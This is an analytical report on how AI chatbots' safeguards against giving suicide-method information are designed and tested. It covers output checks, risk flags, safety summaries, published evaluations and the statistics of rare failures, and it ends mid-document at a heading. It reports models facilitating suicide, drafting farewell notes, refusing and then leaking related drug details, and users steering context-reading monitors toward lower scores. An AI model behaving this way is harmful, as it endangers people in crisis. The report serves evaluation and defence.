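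The earlier flags could still have made up for the miss. One high score is weak evidence about the next reply, but 23 over several months are a good reason to treat every later reply more cautiously, even when the system finds nothing wrong with the latest message.

### Four designs

A company can give a check different amounts of the conversation. The fourth design below is an illustration, although some existing systems resemble it.

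| What the check uses | What it catches | What can influence it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply only | Method information that is recognisable in the reply itself | The wording of the main model's draft | It passes an ordinary fact that an earlier plan has made dangerous |
| The last exchange | Also short answers, such as "yes", that depend on the question | The draft and the user's latest message | It misses a plan stated earlier, and a harmless-sounding reason in the latest message may lower the score |
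| The whole conversation | Also replies that are dangerous because of much earlier messages | Everything the user and the main model have written | A long conversation may lower the score, or the check may recognise the danger too late |
| The reply, with a stricter threshold after a risk flag | Also less obvious method information, once an earlier message has raised the flag | The draft, and earlier messages that can only make the check stricter | It still passes ordinary facts, misses warnings that never raise the flag, and stays strict after a mistaken one |

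Many replies make little sense without the question, and a check that reads the last exchange can interpret them with little extra computation. It would not recognise the danger in the man's question about the shop, because he stated his plan forty messages earlier.

### What happens when a check reads everything

The best evidence on the third design comes from *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026). Most of the team works for Sword Health, a healthcare company. In their system, a small classifier outside the main model reads each new user message together with all the earlier turns. If it detects a risk of self-harm or harm to others, a reasoning model checks whether the risk is real. The system then gives the main model a clinical protocol for its next reply. The system does not block replies, so the study measures how well a check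 can recognise danger in context, not how well it can withhold method information.

The researchers generated conversations between a simulated user and two models, GPT-5-chat and Qwen3.5-27B. Five psychologists labelled the conversations, and a conversation counted as risky if at least one of them labelled it risky. The system detected 92% of the risky conversations and passed 85% of the safe ones. With the protocol, the estimated chance of an appropriate response to the risk rose from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for Qwen.

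It was less good at recognising risk at the right moment. It detected only 57% of the individual turns that the psychologists considered risky. In 264 risky conversations, it first flagged risk at the same turn as the psychologists in 55% of cases, one turn later in 14%, and at least two turns later in 21%. In about 8%, it never flagged risk. The psychologists did not always agree on the timing either, and a short delay may matter little if the aim is to offer support. But if the aim is to block method information, a delay of two turns could be enough for that information to reach the user.

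Areias and colleagues found no decline in performance as conversations grew longer, which is encouraging for those who favour checks that use context. But only 47 of the 400 conversations in this comparison had 19 or more turns, which they accept is too few for a firm conclusion. They also did not follow risk across separate conversations, and Adam Raine allegedly had hundreds of chats a day.

Other classifiers that read the whole conversation have given uneven results. Mishra and colleagues tested several on multi-turn conversations that did not concern suicide. They measured how often a classifier scored a randomly chosen harmful conversation above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3 scored almost 1 on software-generated conversations, but only 0.695 on a set built from human-written attacks and ordinary chats. Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 on the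 same set. The harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so a classifier may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. Even so, Llama Guard 3's drop shows that a classifier with access to the whole conversation won't necessarily judge it well.

In *Beyond Simulations*, one user of the mental health chatbot Ash explained a private shorthand for suicidal feelings and later used only the shorthand. Ash's separate classifier missed it, but the main model understood and offered crisis resources. Across 20,000 real conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicide or self-harm risk that the classifier had missed. The main model, the part of the system most exposed to the conversation, had recognised the danger in 77 of them and offered crisis resources. *Beyond Simulations* tested whether Ash offered help, not whether it withheld method information.

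### A warning that can only make the check stricter

The fourth design uses the conversation in one direction. Each conversation starts with the risk flag down and an ordinary threshold, *t*₀. If a classifier gives any message a high enough risk score, the flag goes up and the threshold for replies falls to *t*₁. With *s*(*x*) as the score for a reply *x*, the rule is:

- before a warning, withhold *x* if *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*₀
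- after a warning, withhold *x* if *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*₁, where *t*₁ is lower than *t*₀

Suppose *t*₀ is 0.6 and *t*₁ is 0.2. A reply that hints at method information and scores 0.35 would pass in an ordinary conversation but not after a warning. Any reply that passes after a warning would also have passed before it, so the user cannot write anything that makes the check release a reply it would otherwise have withheld. At worst, the flag is not set and the check works as it would have without one.

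That guarantee depends on the company keeping the ordinary threshold, *t*₀, where it was. If the company relaxed it because it expected the flag to catch dangerous cases, people who never triggered the flag would have less protection than before.

The alleged Raine scores show why this could be useful. A block that acted only on scores above 90% would have caught 23 messages, or 6% of those flagged. A flag with the same threshold would have been set by the first of those 23 messages and applied to every later reply, including the answer to the final image.

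A permanent flag would also accumulate mistakes. If the classifier wrongly raises it for one message in 10,000, someone who sends 3,000 harmless messages has a 26% chance of ending up with a stricter check. At one in 1,000, the chance is 95%. Most heavy users would eventually be flagged, whether or not they had ever been in danger.

An expiry date would limit this. After Ash's classifier confirms a risk of suicide, the system monitors the main model's output more closely for up to five turns, or until the session ends. This is the closest deployed example in the research, but five turns is very short for someone whose crisis lasts all evening. A period of days would be harder to outlast. A trained reviewer could also clear the flag, keeping that decision outside the conversation.

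Mishra and colleagues propose a risk score for the whole session that can switch the system to a stricter policy. One part of the score tracks how much sensitive information the main model has disclosed, and this part never falls if the system only adds to its record. They also suggest letting old entries fade in very long sessions, which allows the score to fall. They warn that even a score that never falls does not guarantee detection.

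A flag also works only if there is an earlier warning. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) grouped 810 conversations by how the chatbot's worrying behaviour developed. In one group it built up gradually, but in another it appeared after the first turn and stayed at a high level. A flag would have little time to help in the second group.

A lower threshold would not catch the answer about the shop either. "It closes at nine" might score 0.01, far below even the stricter threshold. The company could add a second check that reads the whole conversation whenever the flag is up, and withhold the reply if either check scores it high enough. The man might be able to lower the second check's score through what he writes, but the first check would still work as before. Adding the second check would cause more false alarms, because either check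 could mistakenly block a harmless reply.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

If a user mentions a suicide plan and later starts a new chat, the new conversation may contain no sign of the plan. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes a way to carry the warning over. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a "safety summary", a short factual note about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use the note in a later conversation to recognise that an ordinary-looking request may be dangerous, and then refuse to give details, calm the situation or suggest something safer.

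OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. They are separate from ChatGPT's general memory. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much of the past it should cover and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

The main model reads the summary and decides what to do with it, so the summary can improve the model's judgement in context but is not a hard block. A short summary may have an advantage over months of chats because it leaves out most of the material that could influence the model. The same kind of summary could raise the risk flag in the fourth design, but OpenAI does not describe using it that way.

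The company also trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that build up within one conversation. In its tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

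OpenAI gives no starting rates, so we cannot tell from these percentages how often ChatGPT still fails. If the 50% is a relative increase in the share of safe responses, that share might have risen from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. It cannot have started above 67%, because the new figure would then exceed 100%. By the same reasoning, the starting rate across conversations was at most 72%. On this reading, the older version failed at least a third of the long-conversation tests and more than a quarter of those across conversations. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so these rates would not apply to ordinary use.

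The results also do not separate replies that contained method information from those that were unsafe in other ways. The 50% gain in single conversations may come more from the new training than from the summaries, which OpenAI designed to carry information between conversations.

OpenAI evaluated the summaries more than 4,000 times, and they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, an average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries had small errors or, much more worryingly, that about 83% were perfect and 17% were completely wrong.

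A wrong summary could cause harm. If it recorded a novelist's plot as her own plan, ChatGPT might respond cautiously to her harmless questions for as long as OpenAI kept the note. Recording a real plan as the plot of a novel would start the next conversation with a false reassurance, from a part of the system that the main model has learned to rely on. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns that memory can carry a mistaken assumption from one session to another, and that reviewers who sample replies without the history may miss how the system reuses it. The user may not be able to see the stored information either.

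OpenAI could remove the second danger by allowing summaries only to increase caution, as with the risk flag. A falsely reassuring summary could then not release method information, though a false warning would still cause trouble. Because summaries are stored for a limited time, false warnings eventually expire, but a true warning may also expire while the person is still in danger.

### Testing both designs on the same conversations

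Running both kinds of check on the same long conversations and draft replies could largely settle whether a check should read the conversation or only the reply. Clinicians would first read the full conversations and decide which replies contained method information. Researchers would then set each check's threshold so that all of them blocked the same share of harmless replies, and count the dangerous replies each one missed. They would count replies that were dangerous on their own separately from those that were dangerous only because of earlier messages, since a single miss rate would hide the difference between the two.

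A second test would keep the reply fixed and change what came before it. Researchers could place "It closes at nine" after a conversation about a shopping trip, after a stated suicide plan, and after the same plan followed by 300 friendly messages. A check that reads only the reply would give it the same risk score each time. A good check that also reads the conversation should give a low score in the first case and a high score in the other two. If the third score fell back towards the first, the friendly messages would have made the check worse at recognising the danger.

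Areias and colleagues have already used part of the method. They kept each conversation identical until the system first confirmed a risk, then continued it once with their safety system and once without. They did not compare their safety system with a check that read only the replies, and their conversations were much shorter than those in the lawsuits.

If replies that are dangerous only in context, such as a shop's opening hours, are rare, a company could reasonably use a check for method information that ignores the conversation and leave those replies to the main model. If they are common, the company would need to add a check that reads the conversation and accept more false alarms.

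## What tests of long conversations have found

Most published tests do not compare one kind of check with another. They measure how well the main model replies to people in distress, and testers have four ways to do this:

- ask the model a single question and mark the answer
- give it a long dialogue that already exists, and mark only the reply it adds
- have it talk with a simulated user, an AI model that plays a person in distress and reacts to each reply
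- take a real conversation between a person and an older model, and have a newer model continue it

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Single questions

In August 2025, the month the Raines sued OpenAI, the research organisation RAND published a study that is a useful baseline for single questions. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times per chatbot, and collected 9,000 answers. Clinicians had rated each question's risk. Repeating the questions was useful because a chatbot might refuse a question 99 times and answer it once.

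ChatGPT and Claude always gave direct answers to the least risky questions and never to the riskiest. For the questions in between, whether they answered directly did not follow the clinicians' risk ratings. Each question was asked on its own, so the study could not show how the same chatbots would respond after two hundred messages.

All three companies have since replaced those models, and the newest ones have little room left to improve in their replies to single messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the company's tests of five recent versions of Claude in seven languages. Without a system prompt, these versions gave harmless replies to between 98.8% and 99.7% of risky messages about suicide and self-harm.

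Anthropic judges whether a reply is harmless by whether it helps with the harm, which is a better measure than whether the model refused. When users asked about illegal drugs, Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give closely related practical details. Anyone counting refusals would have marked those replies as safe. Anthropic describes this pattern for drugs and not for suicide, but a test for information about suicide methods would have to catch it.

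### Fixed dialogues

OpenAI's production benchmarks are sets of difficult conversations based on real use of ChatGPT. The model receives the conversation so far and adds one reply, and a grader checks whether that reply breaks OpenAI's policy. Every model gets the same earlier messages, so the results are fairly comparable across models.

The drawback is that the model has to continue a conversation containing replies it did not write. Some may be agreeable replies that it would never have given, and the test does not measure whether it would have steered the user towards help twenty messages earlier. A test that scores only one reply also cannot show a model getting gradually worse.

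OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports separate results for self-harm instructions and self-harm intent. In hard cases about instructions, the share of acceptable replies rose from 80.5% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 89.0% for the October version, which still broke the policy in 11% of cases. That rate should be far lower in ordinary use. Both versions did better on intent.

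On the same day, OpenAI published a second set of results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In more than 1,000 challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated evaluation rated 91% of the updated model's replies as fully in line with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, against 77% for the August version. This standard is stricter than avoiding a violation, because a reply could fail it without containing anything dangerous, for example by not directing the person to a helpline.

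The share of replies that fell short dropped from 23% to 9%. This reduction of about 61% roughly matches the 65% reduction that OpenAI separately estimated in real use. OpenAI also asked clinicians to compare the new model's replies with those of GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, and they found 52% fewer undesired answers on suicide and self-harm from the new model. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. The 91% score is therefore the share of replies that met OpenAI's written standard, and a clinician might well disagree with some of those marks.

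OpenAI also built a set of long conversations from real-world scenarios, selecting ones more likely to make the model fail. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in them, but it did not define reliability or give the length of the conversations. If the figure refers to whole conversations, fewer than one in twenty failed. If it refers to individual replies, many more conversations could have failed. At exactly 95% per reply, and with independent failures, a conversation with 30 replies would have only a 21% chance of having no failures.

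An OpenAI chart covers long conversations in which the user asks for suicide or self-harm instructions. According to the caption, the October model is safer than its predecessor, and its safety "holds up better" as conversations get longer. This is some of the most direct evidence available on whether models trained to refuse method information keep refusing as a conversation goes on. It supports OpenAI's claim of progress, though the model's safety may still decline somewhat in longer conversations.

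The dialogues in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are harder in another way, because typically no single message reveals that the user intends harm, but the whole conversation can, as with the man who describes a plan and then asks when a shop closes. OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra on all of these tests, which cover self-harm and violence.

### Simulated users

A simulated user can adapt to what the model writes. If the model concedes a little, the next message can ask for more, and if it responds well, the conversation may calm down, as it might with a real person. This method therefore shows how a model's behaviour develops better than a fixed dialogue does, but each model is tested on a slightly different conversation.

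For Anthropic's tests, policy experts write a description of a user, including what the user wants and how they will try to get it. Claude Opus 4.6 then writes that user's messages. Because the simulated user and the model being tested come from the same family, the simulated user may fail to raise topics or use phrasings that Claude handles badly.

OpenAI's simulated users are deliberately adversarial. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of acceptable replies on self-harm had fallen from 0.967 to 0.901 when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the previous ChatGPT model. Its fixed-dialogue test hardly changed:

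| Version | Fixed dialogues | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.875 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.937 | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.934 | 0.901 |

The share of bad replies to simulated users rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. If OpenAI had used only the fixed dialogues, it would have concluded that the new model was as good as the old one, which is a strong argument for testing with users who react. The earlier 3.3% was a very good result, though, and the August model still did better than the May version.

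OpenAI released the model anyway. It had also tried the model with real users and had not seen an increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. It said it would investigate why the two results differed.

One explanation is that the simulated users are more persistent or more manipulative than real people. Another is that such conversations are too rare for an online trial to detect the change. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 500 in a million. If one in fifty of those came from a conversation as hard as the simulated ones, a million messages would include only ten, and the expected number of bad replies would rise from about 0.3 to 1. A trial would need to be far larger to distinguish those numbers reliably. The online result is therefore good evidence about typical conversations but much weaker evidence about the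 kind that worry the Raines.

#### Replies and conversations

OpenAI's 0.901 can't be compared directly with the 60% that Fable 5.1 scored in Anthropic's conversations about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt. OpenAI counts acceptable replies, while Anthropic counts conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so a single poor reply can fail the whole conversation.

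If each reply is acceptable with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the chance that all *n* replies in a conversation are acceptable is

*P*(all acceptable) = *pⁿ*

With ten replies and *p* = 0.901, the result is 35%. Conversely, a score of 60% for ten-reply conversations corresponds to a score of about 95% for individual replies. Real failures probably cluster in a few bad conversations, which would make the 35% too low. The apparent gap between 90% and 60% could therefore come entirely from how each company counts. The calculation cannot show which model is safer, because the two companies also use different scenarios and standards.

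Anthropic's multi-turn scores are also imprecise. The margin of error on Fable 5.1's 60% score is 14 percentage points. If that is an ordinary 95% confidence interval, the test used roughly 45 to 50 conversations. The 94% score on Claude.ai would then mean that about three conversations failed, and one more or fewer failure would change the score by about two points.

#### Outside tests

The largest independent test so far is by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems. In August 2026 it published more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants released from May 2024 onwards. The variants came from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Automated judges scored the conversations on 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood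 effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they were more likely than older ones to help users reach human support. The newest models still reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing when details suggested the story was about the user's own suicide, and in a few cases they helped write farewell notes. A farewell note need not contain method information, so a hard block would have let these replies through.

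Transluce could test GPT-4o only through the API, the interface developers use to build their own products, because the model is no longer available in ChatGPT. So its results do not show exactly how the ChatGPT that Adam Raine used would have behaved.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the study assessed, gave Transluce anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with their chatbots. Transluce used it to make the simulated users more realistic. It has published the simulated users, all the transcripts and a template of its legal agreements with the companies, so other researchers can check the marking. OpenAI and Anthropic provide much less information about their own tests.

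Other outside groups have also built tests. VERA-MH, an open-source project led by the mental health company Spring Health, uses AI models both to play the user and to judge the replies. In the 810 conversations run with the SIM-VAIL auditing framework, risk built up gradually in some cases and appeared almost at once in others, a difference that a single score per conversation would hide. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI companies, added DistressBench in October 2026.

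These conversations are long only compared with a single question. Transluce's average about 20 messages, or ten exchanges, and the company mpathic ran 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. The Raines' lawyers describe much heavier use, with hundreds of chats a day after months of daily conversation. Staying safe for 15 turns is still a meaningful result, since many failures appear within that range. But if trained refusal weakens mainly after hundreds of turns, these tests would miss it.

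### Real conversations continued by a new model

Simulated users are only as realistic as their designers can make them. Anthropic avoids this problem by starting from real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users of older Claude models shared through a feedback button. A newer model then continues these conversations, which shows whether it can recover from an older model's mistakes. This matters because companies often replace a model while people are in the middle of long conversations with it.

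In late 2025, Anthropic published results from three kinds of test, all without its system prompt:

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Conversations of several turns | Continued real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Models that score almost the same on single messages can differ widely on continued conversations. Opus 4.1 is less than two points behind the newer models on single messages, but 55 points behind Opus 4.5 on continued conversations. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are practically tied on single messages and 18 points apart on continued conversations.

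Anthropic considers the continued conversations the harder test, but Opus 4.5 scored higher on them than on ordinary multi-turn conversations. The two tests use different conversations, so a difference of a few points between their scores means little. People who press a feedback button may also differ from people who don't share their worst conversations.

Opus 4.5 scored 86% and Fable 5.1 scored 60% nine months later. Claude may have become much worse, but these scores aren't enough to establish that. Anthropic updates its tests regularly, which can change a score by itself, and its September 2026 results do not include Opus 4.5. Claude Fable 5 scored 96% on Claude.ai in its own system card and 100% in the card for Fable 5.1. To measure progress over a year, Anthropic would have to run every model on the same set of conversations.

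Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model's mental health results were comparable to those of Opus 5.

### How few tests isolate method information

A poor score in most of these tests could mean that the model supplied method information, or that it was cold, preachy or too quick to agree. Anthropic's multi-turn tests check whether Claude asks clarifying questions, provides resources without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and sharing too much. Only the check for sharing too much concerns method information. A model that failed 40% of these conversations without ever revealing a method would score worse than one whose only failures were the 6% in which it revealed one.

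The main tests compare as follows. "Off" means that the company tested the main model without its outer protections.

| Test | Length | Who plays the user | Who grades | System-level safeguards | Method information scored separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hard cases, October 2025 | One reply | Fixed messages | Language models | Not stated | Yes, as "instructions" |
| OpenAI, long conversations, October 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | One chart covers requests for instructions |
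| OpenAI, hard cases, August 2026 | One reply | Fixed messages | Not stated | Off | No |
| OpenAI, simulated users, August 2026 | "Extended" | AI model | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| OpenAI, hidden intent, September 2026 | Several messages | Not stated | Not stated | With and without safety summaries | No |
| Anthropic, continued conversations, late 2025 | Not stated | Real users of older models | Not stated | No system prompt; others not stated | No |
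| Anthropic, single messages, September 2026 | One message | Fixed messages | Not stated | Off | No, but a failure means helping with the harm |
| Anthropic, several turns, September 2026 | Not stated | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | Off | No |
| Transluce, August 2026 | About 20 messages | AI model | AI judges | Some tests matched the consumer apps | No, but judges looked for facilitating suicide |

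OpenAI's published results have become less specific. Its October 2025 results scored instructions separately, but its August 2026 results for the same family of benchmarks give only a single score for self-harm. That score was almost the same for the last two models, at 0.937 and 0.934. It could have stayed flat even if replies containing instructions became more common, as long as other replies improved.

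The same problem affects the fall from 0.967 to 0.901 with simulated users. If the extra violations were mostly replies that encouraged hopelessness, better training is the natural remedy and a hard block would do little, but an output check should catch them if they were instructions. OpenAI presumably knows which kind they were, because its graders had to find a violation in each of those replies.

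There are reasonable arguments for a broad score that covers more than method information. A reply that romanticises death can be dangerous without any practical detail, and a company that optimised only for withholding method information might produce a model that does so but is otherwise cruel. A company could publish both a broad score and a separate figure for how often the model gave method information. It could report the separate figure as a share of conversations, of replies, and of conversations in which the user asked for such information, without revealing the content.

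Graders would need a clear definition to mark replies consistently. A reply can decline to give one fact and then give closely related ones, as Fable 5.1 did when it refused questions about drugs and then added practical detail. Graders would therefore have to mark the whole reply, including anything after the refusal.

Researchers could start with Transluce's published transcripts, without waiting for the companies. They could have clinicians mark a sample only for method information, train an automated judge on those marks, and run it on all 50,000 conversations. If recent models really did almost never facilitate suicide, the number of conversations flagged should be close to zero, and any exceptions would help build a better check.

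### Testing the model or the product

OpenAI and Anthropic often test the main model without its outer protections, which at Anthropic include real-time probes and later monitoring. This makes sense when engineers want to improve the model, because they would not see its failures if an output check caught every bad reply.

Users get the whole product, including the outer checks. A score that excludes those checks probably makes the product look worse at withholding method information than it is, but it also leaves out the harm the checks do. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign single messages about suicide and self-harm, but that figure can't count supportive replies that a separate classifier would have blocked by mistake. With the Claude.ai system prompt, the model refused 0.45% of the benign messages.

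Anthropic's two sets of results show how much the surroundings can matter. These are the shares of conversations about suicide and self-harm in which each model behaved appropriately throughout, with margins of error in percentage points:

| Model | No system prompt | Claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
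| Claude Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |

Adding the system prompt almost reverses the order. Fable 5 moves from last to first, and Opus 5 from first to joint last. The margins of error are wide enough that the order could change again in another run, but nobody could have predicted the second column from the first. Either column may not apply to an app that a company builds on one of these models with its own instructions.

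Even the second column does not describe the finished product, because it still leaves out the checks that Anthropic applies in production.

Transluce came closer to testing finished products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access to study how their consumer chatbots differ from the versions that developers use. It found that the consumer chatbots showed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer than the developer versions.

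This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, where the Claude.ai system prompt raised every model's score, but the two findings may be compatible. Transluce generalised across several developers and 14 behaviours, which could hide a large gain for one company's models on one topic. Anthropic also fails a whole conversation for one inappropriate reply, so its score can be lowered by lapses in wording that Transluce's judges may not have looked for.

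Output checks may still be useful despite Transluce's finding. If recent models almost never facilitate suicide in conversations of about ten exchanges, an output check has almost nothing to block, and a product with one will score about the same as one without. The difference would appear only in conversations long or difficult enough to make the main model fail. The finding does weaken a company's claim that its consumer app is much safer than its bare model if the company has published no test of the app.

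Some tests include part of the system around the model. OpenAI ran its hidden-intent conversations with and without the safety summaries that carry warnings from one chat to another. The Youth AI Safety Institute used ordinary parent-linked ChatGPT accounts, so its finding that alerts did not arrive applies to the product families use. Outsiders who test a live product get realistic results, but they usually cannot tell whether a safe reply came from the model's training or from a separate check.

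Companies are willing to measure ability with safeguards on. The benchmark table in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its newest model, generally gives scores for coding, computer use and scientific research with the safeguards active, and notes the exceptions. That is the right choice for customers, who want to know what they will get. Parents have at least as good a reason to want suicide and self-harm tests run with the safeguards active.

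Running every test twice, once on the main model alone for the engineers and once through the complete product, would meet both needs. It would take less work to run the output check on just the replies that a grader has already marked as containing method information. In OpenAI's hard cases about instructions, 11% of the October 2025 model's replies broke the policy. The share of those replies that the output check let through would give an estimate of how often it misses replies that trained refusal failed to prevent.

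## Can any test show that a block never fails?

The Raines want refusals that "cannot be circumvented". Even if OpenAI tested 1,000 long conversations and no method information reached the user, the next conversation could be the first failure. The same would be true after a million clean conversations. A test can put an upper limit on how often a block fails, but it cannot show that the block never fails.

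### What a clean test shows

Let *p* be the chance that a conversation ends in a failure, and suppose that *n* conversations are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the others. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits reasonably well with a clean test, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

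*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/*n*, because at any higher rate, *n* trials with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean conversations | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Medical researchers have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that did not appear in trials, and it also works for subgroups. If only 100 of the 1,000 clean conversations involved teenagers, the limit for teenagers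 is 3%, ten times the overall limit.

The rule also makes many perfect scores look less impressive. Claude Fable 5 scored 100% in Anthropic's multi-turn test on suicide and self-harm with the Claude.ai system prompt. If that test used about 50 conversations, as the margins of error suggest, the score is compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. Some reports don't give enough information for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if the report gives neither the number of trials nor a rounding rule.

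If two models both show no failures in a test, the test cannot show which is safer. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes models that typically show no failures in 2,000 runs each. One such model might fail once in 2,000 runs and another once in a billion. So if a model showed no failures before a company added a safeguard, another test with no failures can't prove that the safeguard helped.

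*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states this as a theorem. If harm is rare enough compared with the largest test anyone can run, finding no failures is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the questions are. A block that fails once in a million conversations would pass a test of 1,000 conversations 99.9% of the time, but one that fails ten times as often would still pass 99% of the time. The theorem depends on what the testers count as harm. If they also count replies that only hint at method information, they will have more events to measure, and a change in the number of these near misses could warn them of a change in the number of actual failures.

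The grader matters too. If an automated judge recognises only half of the failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*.

### Adding length

The rule of three treats each conversation as one trial, however long it is. To take account of length, let *h*(*t*) be the chance of a failure at turn *t* if there has been none before it. The chance of reaching turn *T* without a failure is

*S*(*T*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*T*))

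Medical researchers use the same formula to study how long patients survive. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applied it to conversations of up to eight rounds, counting a model's first wrong answer as the failure.

Suppose the chance of a failure is 0.0001 at each of the first 50 turns, and 0.002 at each of the next 250 as the model's trained behavior weakens. The chance that a conversation has had no failure is 0.9999⁵⁰, or 99.5%, by turn 50 and 0.995 × 0.998²⁵⁰, or about 60%, by turn 300. The share of conversations with a failure therefore rises from 0.5% to about 40%.

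Tests that use only short conversations could easily miss this. If risk rises with length, a few very long conversations can reveal more than many short ones. With these rates, a test of 1,000 ten-turn conversations has a 37% chance of showing no failures, and the company could then report an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. A test of ten 300-turn conversations would show at least one failure 99% of the time, with less than a third as many turns in total.

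The rates in this example are invented, but a risk that rises during a conversation is realistic. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), three open models had a high rate of safe responses on the first turn, but the rate fell to as low as 15% later.

Some researchers try to prove a minimum level of safety mathematically instead of estimating it from samples, but the guarantee can still weaken as a conversation gets longer. If a proof guarantees that each turn is safe with a probability of 99%, multiplying over 300 turns guarantees only a 5% chance that the whole conversation is safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gets a stronger guarantee by using regularities in how conversations develop. The six models it tested were safer in practice than the guaranteed minimum.

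### When failures cluster

The survival formula allows for turns that influence one another, because each *h*(*t*) is the chance of a failure at turn *t* given that none has happened before. But testers often report the share of all replies at each turn that were unsafe, which is simpler. Using those shares in the formula instead is valid only if failures at different turns are independent, and they usually aren't.

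*TAF-MED* (2026) shows how large the error can be. It tested models in 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves. Replies were unsafe 26.4% of the time at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. If those failures had been independent, about 87% of conversations would have contained at least one. In fact, 71.6% did, because the failures were concentrated in some of the conversations.

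Clustering changes the 300-turn example even more. Suppose the average failure rate of 0.002 after turn 50 comes entirely from one conversation in ten, in which the model has drifted badly and fails at 2% of turns. Nearly all of the drifted conversations would fail by turn 300, so about 10% of all conversations would fail instead of 40%. The total number of dangerous replies would be the same, but a few people would receive all of them, about five each on average.

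When failures cluster in a few questions, a test also covers less than its number of attempts suggests. *Beyond Simulations* repeated RAND's 30 questions about suicide, and GPT-5.1 gave direct answers to the six riskiest about 14% of the time. Almost all of these answers came from one question, which it answered directly in 81 of 100 attempts. The rate for the other five was about 0.2%, so if the set had not included that question, asking each of the others another thousand times would not have revealed the problem.

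Transluce's tests have the same limitation, because their 50,000 conversations include only about 650 for each model variant, with 157 simulated users. If a variant never failed in those conversations, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.5%, assuming every conversation was independent. If the result depended entirely on which simulated user was talking, there would effectively be only 157 trials, and the limit would be about 1.9%. The correct limit is probably between the two. Neither limit covers kinds of people who weren't simulated.

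### How many people a small rate affects

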